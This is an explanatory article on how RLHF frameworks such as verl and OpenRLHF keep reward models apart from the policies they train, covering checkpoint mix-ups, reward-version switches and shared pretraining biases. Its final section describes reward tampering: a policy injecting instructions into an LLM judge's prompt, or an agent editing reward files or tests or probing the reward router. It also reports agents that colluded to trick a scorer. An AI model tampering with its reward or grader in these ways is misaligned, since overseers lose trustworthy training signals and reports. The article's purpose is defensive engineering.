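Ding's *Reward Loop* describes how verl computes rewards by default, as of February 2026. Each reward model runs as an independent server behind a router. To score an answer, a worker sends the question and answer to the router over HTTP. The router forwards the request to a server, and the worker reads one number from the reply.

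The reward server sends its score as text, with no link to the computation graph that produced it. The trainer can use the score to calculate an advantage, but a backward pass can't continue into the reward server because the message contains only the score. Running the reward model in a separate process would not guarantee this by itself, since workers that train one large model together exchange gradients on purpose.

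The reward server can run on its own GPUs or share the policy's GPUs. When they share, which is the default in verl, the server waits until the policy has finished the whole batch. On its own GPUs, the server scores each answer as soon as it is ready. Gradients can't pass between the reward server and the policy in either arrangement.

OpenRLHF has a similar option. The developer starts a reward server with its own model path and gives the trainer the server's address. The trainer never loads the reward model, so it can't put that model's weights in its optimiser. However, the same setting accepts the path to a Python file, which OpenRLHF imports and runs. The function in that file returns a tensor, and if it runs a neural network, the developer should again use a no-gradient block.

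Scoring can fail and still return a number. In Ding's example of a reward model that judges in words, the code looks for a whole number in the last paragraph of the judgement and returns 0 if it can't read one. If someone loads a model that never learned this format, every answer could score 0, and the job would keep running even though GRPO had nothing to learn from.

### What separate processes leave open

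The reward server loads whatever checkpoint the developer specifies. A wrong path may cause no error, because loading code usually checks the names and shapes of the weights but not where they came from. The risk is greatest with the critic and the reward model, because if the critic started as a copy of the reward model, all the names and shapes may match. If the server then loaded the critic's checkpoint by mistake, it would compute rewards with weights trained on the value loss, even though no gradient ever passed between the two models.

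verl keeps the roles apart on disk. verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training* (August 2026) shows a folder for each saved step, with an `actor` folder for the policy and a `critic` folder for the value model. Each has its own weights, optimiser state and random-number state. With the Megatron training engine, each role's folder also has a manifest that records the role, the architecture and the step. verl writes the manifest last, so its presence also shows that the save finished.

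The layout has no folder for the reward model. This is reasonable, since training doesn't change that model, but restoring the policy and critic doesn't restore the reward model used to train them. An engineer searching a run's folder for a model that outputs scores would find only the critic.

Adapters are easier to mix up than full models. A full policy checkpoint has a language head and a critic has a value head, so verl's strict loading should reject a swap. But verl can save only the LoRA weights, which shrinks a 27-billion-parameter model's checkpoint from about 54 gigabytes to 150 megabytes. When loading these smaller checkpoints, it allows missing weights and rejects only unexpected ones. If the policy and critic have the same backbone and their adapters cover the same layers, a program that uses the same names for both could load one in place of the other without an error. An adapter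 also works as intended only on the backbone it was trained with, which the file does not include.

Replacing the reward model during a run creates another problem, because two reward models' scores have no common zero point. Suppose a new reward model ranks every pair of answers as the old one does but scores each answer 2 points higher. The policy writes four answers, which the old model would score 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the router sends the first two to a server with the old model and the last two to one with the new model, the scores are 1.0, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.0. Their average is 1.5, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.5, −0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Training would then make the two worst answers more likely, although either reward model alone would rank all four correctly.

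Scoring the whole group with either model would give advantages of 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. PPO's critic has learned to predict the old scores, so even after a clean switch between batches, every answer would seem about 2 points better than expected until the critic learned the new scores.

A trainer can also keep using an old reward model's scores after switching to a new one. verl-omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* shows a trainer that skips scoring if a batch already has scores. This avoids scoring answers twice, but its check tests only whether scores exist. If scored answers were waiting in a queue when the reward model changed, they would keep the old model's scores.

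### A resumed run that goes wrong

Suppose a team trains a policy with PPO in verl, using version 1 of a reward model. By step 200 they notice that version 1 favours long answers. They stop the run, train version 2, and resume with a command that overrides the reward model's path in the configuration file, which still points to version 1.

A machine fails at step 300, just after a save, and an automatic script restarts the job from the configuration file, without the override. With verl's resume mode set to "auto", the program loads the most recent valid checkpoint from the output folder, as Huawei Cloud explains in its guide to the library. This restores the policy and critic exactly as they were at step 300, with the right optimiser states, but the reward server loads version 1.

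Suppose the policy now writes a good 100-word answer 95% of the time and a padded 400-word answer 5% of the time. Version 1 gives 100-word answers the same score as version 2 but adds 0.01 for every word beyond 100. The table ignores the KL penalty and treats each answer as one step.

| | Before the failure (version 2) | After the restart (version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
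| Score of the padded answer | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Advantage of the good answer | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Advantage of the padded answer | −0.57 | 2.43 |
| Average reward in the log | 0.97 | 1.12 |

The padded answer's advantage has changed from negative to large and positive. Once the critic adjusts and predicts 1.12, the good answer's advantage becomes −0.12, so training starts to discourage it. If the policy eventually wrote only padded answers, the logged average reward would be 3.4, while version 2 would score the same answers at 0.4.

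The small jump at the restart might go unnoticed, and the climb after it would look like successful training. The in-process tests for separation would pass because version 1 doesn't change after it loads. To detect the problem, an engineer would have to compare the reward model's hash, or its scores on fixed answers, with a record made before the failure.

The program has to keep a separate record of which reward model it used, because the policy's and critic's weights don't identify the reward model that trained them. This problem is specific to the reward model. Prime Intellect's training software doesn't save the generation engine, because a restart can reload the right policy weights from the trainer's checkpoint.

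According to OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, the program starts training from scratch if the checkpoint folder exists but contains no valid checkpoint. This is convenient for scripts that use one command for first runs and restarts, but a damaged checkpoint could send the policy back to step 0. OpenRLHF also has a separate option for saving the value network, so developers should check in advance that a PPO run can restore it.

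### Keeping versions apart

The frameworks document some practices that would prevent these faults, mostly for the models in training. Both verl and inclusionAI's software have a separate recovery folder for the critic. RL-Kernel, a small open project, tracks the active version of the policy's weights and keeps the previous version if an update fails. Applying the same practices to reward models is ordinary engineering advice.

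| Practice | Documented by a framework | Ordinary engineering advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate folders and optimiser states for each role | verl and inclusionAI, for the critic and the model being trained | Keep reward models outside the run's output folder |
| Role and step saved with the weights | verl, with Megatron | Refuse to load a checkpoint with the wrong role |
| Read-only reward checkpoints | – | Give the training job no permission to change them |
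| Content hashes | verl, as a checksum on policy weights in transit | Hash the reward model and compare it at every start |
| A version with every score | RL-Kernel, for policy weights only | Return the reward model's hash with the score |
| Explicit promotion of a new model | verl lets developers run their own code after each save, for example to register a checkpoint | Require approval before a reward model enters use |

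Read-only files and hashes protect against different mistakes. Making the reward model's files read-only stops an export of the critic from overwriting them, but a script can still load the wrong folder. Checking a hash catches that mistake, though it can't restore an overwritten file. The hash should cover the tokenizer, prompt template and configuration as well as the weights, because a change to any of them can change the scores.

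Some servers also normalise scores using a running mean and standard deviation. The score then depends on what the server has already scored, so a restart could change it even if every file has the right hash. Freezing both statistics and storing them with the reward model avoids this.

In the resumed run, the policy's checkpoint would have recorded version 2's hash, and the restart script would have stopped when the server reported version 1's. In the group of four answers, the trainer would have detected that two versions had produced the scores and could have rescored all four answers with one version.

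Promotion means that a reward model enters use only when someone approves that exact version, and never because it happens to be the newest file in a folder. A careful switch happens between batches:

1. The trainer stops sending answers to the old model and either finishes or discards those in the queue.
2. The team checks the new model's hash and its accuracy on held-out pairs, and rescales its scores as OpenAI did in 2019.
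3. Every reward server loads the new version and reports its hash.
4. With PPO, the critic trains alone for a few steps before the policy resumes. OpenRLHF has a setting that does this at the start of a run.
5. The next checkpoint records the new version and the step at which it took over.

verl's save hook could write that last record, but verl warns that with asynchronous saving the hook may run before all the files are on disk. A program should not register a checkpoint as complete at that point.

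### Separate checkpoints with a common ancestor

Two checkpoints that share no memory, files or gradients can still make the same mistakes because both began as the same language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

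Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference was of medium size and held across 54 versions of the questions. The underlying language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

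To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward. If they give a token probabilities $p$ and $q$, its score is

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The second factor is positive when the second model favours the token, and the first factor keeps the score small for tokens that neither model would write. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 scores about 0.31. A token with probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$ scores only 0.0000035, even though the ratio between its probabilities is much larger. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 with Llama 3 in 21 pairings of different model sizes, and "Freedom" leaned further towards Llama than "Love" in every one.

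They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. That amount did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen, which leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma's.

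Two reward models from another project still differed after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its biases too.

The study doesn't show how much these biases affect RLHF. It mostly tested one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies against the reward models to see whether the policies picked up the same preferences. They also compared reward models with one another, not with policies from the same ancestor. Still, the results give a reason to expect a policy and reward model from the same base model to share errors. If the base model overvalues some kind of answer, the policy may write that answer often, the reward model may score it highly, and the KL penalty will discourage the policy from moving away from it.

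A second reward model is a weaker check on a run if it shares a base model with the first than if it comes from a different family, even if each has its own checkpoint and server. A model from a different family still has its own biases, so disagreement between the two shows only that a person should look at the answers.

### When the policy can reach the scorer

Process separation relies on the policy affecting the reward server only through the answers it submits for scoring. Even then, an answer can contain text aimed at the reward model. In Ding's example, the reward model writes a judgment that ends with a number, and the program inserts the policy's answer into the reward model's prompt. The policy could therefore learn to write instructions that persuade the reward model to give a high number.

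A policy that uses tools has more ways to interfere with its reward. verl supports agents that call tools over several turns, and some coding agents can edit files, run programs and use a network. If such an agent can write to the folder that holds the reward model or the tests that grade its code, it can change the scorer. If it can reach the reward router, it can submit trial answers until one scores well. Neither requires a gradient, and both are forms of the reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues described in 2019.

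*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that OpenAI agents had worked together for days to trick a scorer into accepting cheats. This happened in an evaluation, not in RLHF training.

The defences are standard computer security measures. The agent's tools should run under an account that can't read or write the reward model's files, on a network that can't reach the reward router or the training controller. The tests that decide the reward should run on a fresh copy of the agent's work, in an environment the agent has never controlled. The scorer should also write its logs somewhere the agent can't edit, so that engineers can compare the logged scores with the rewards used in training.
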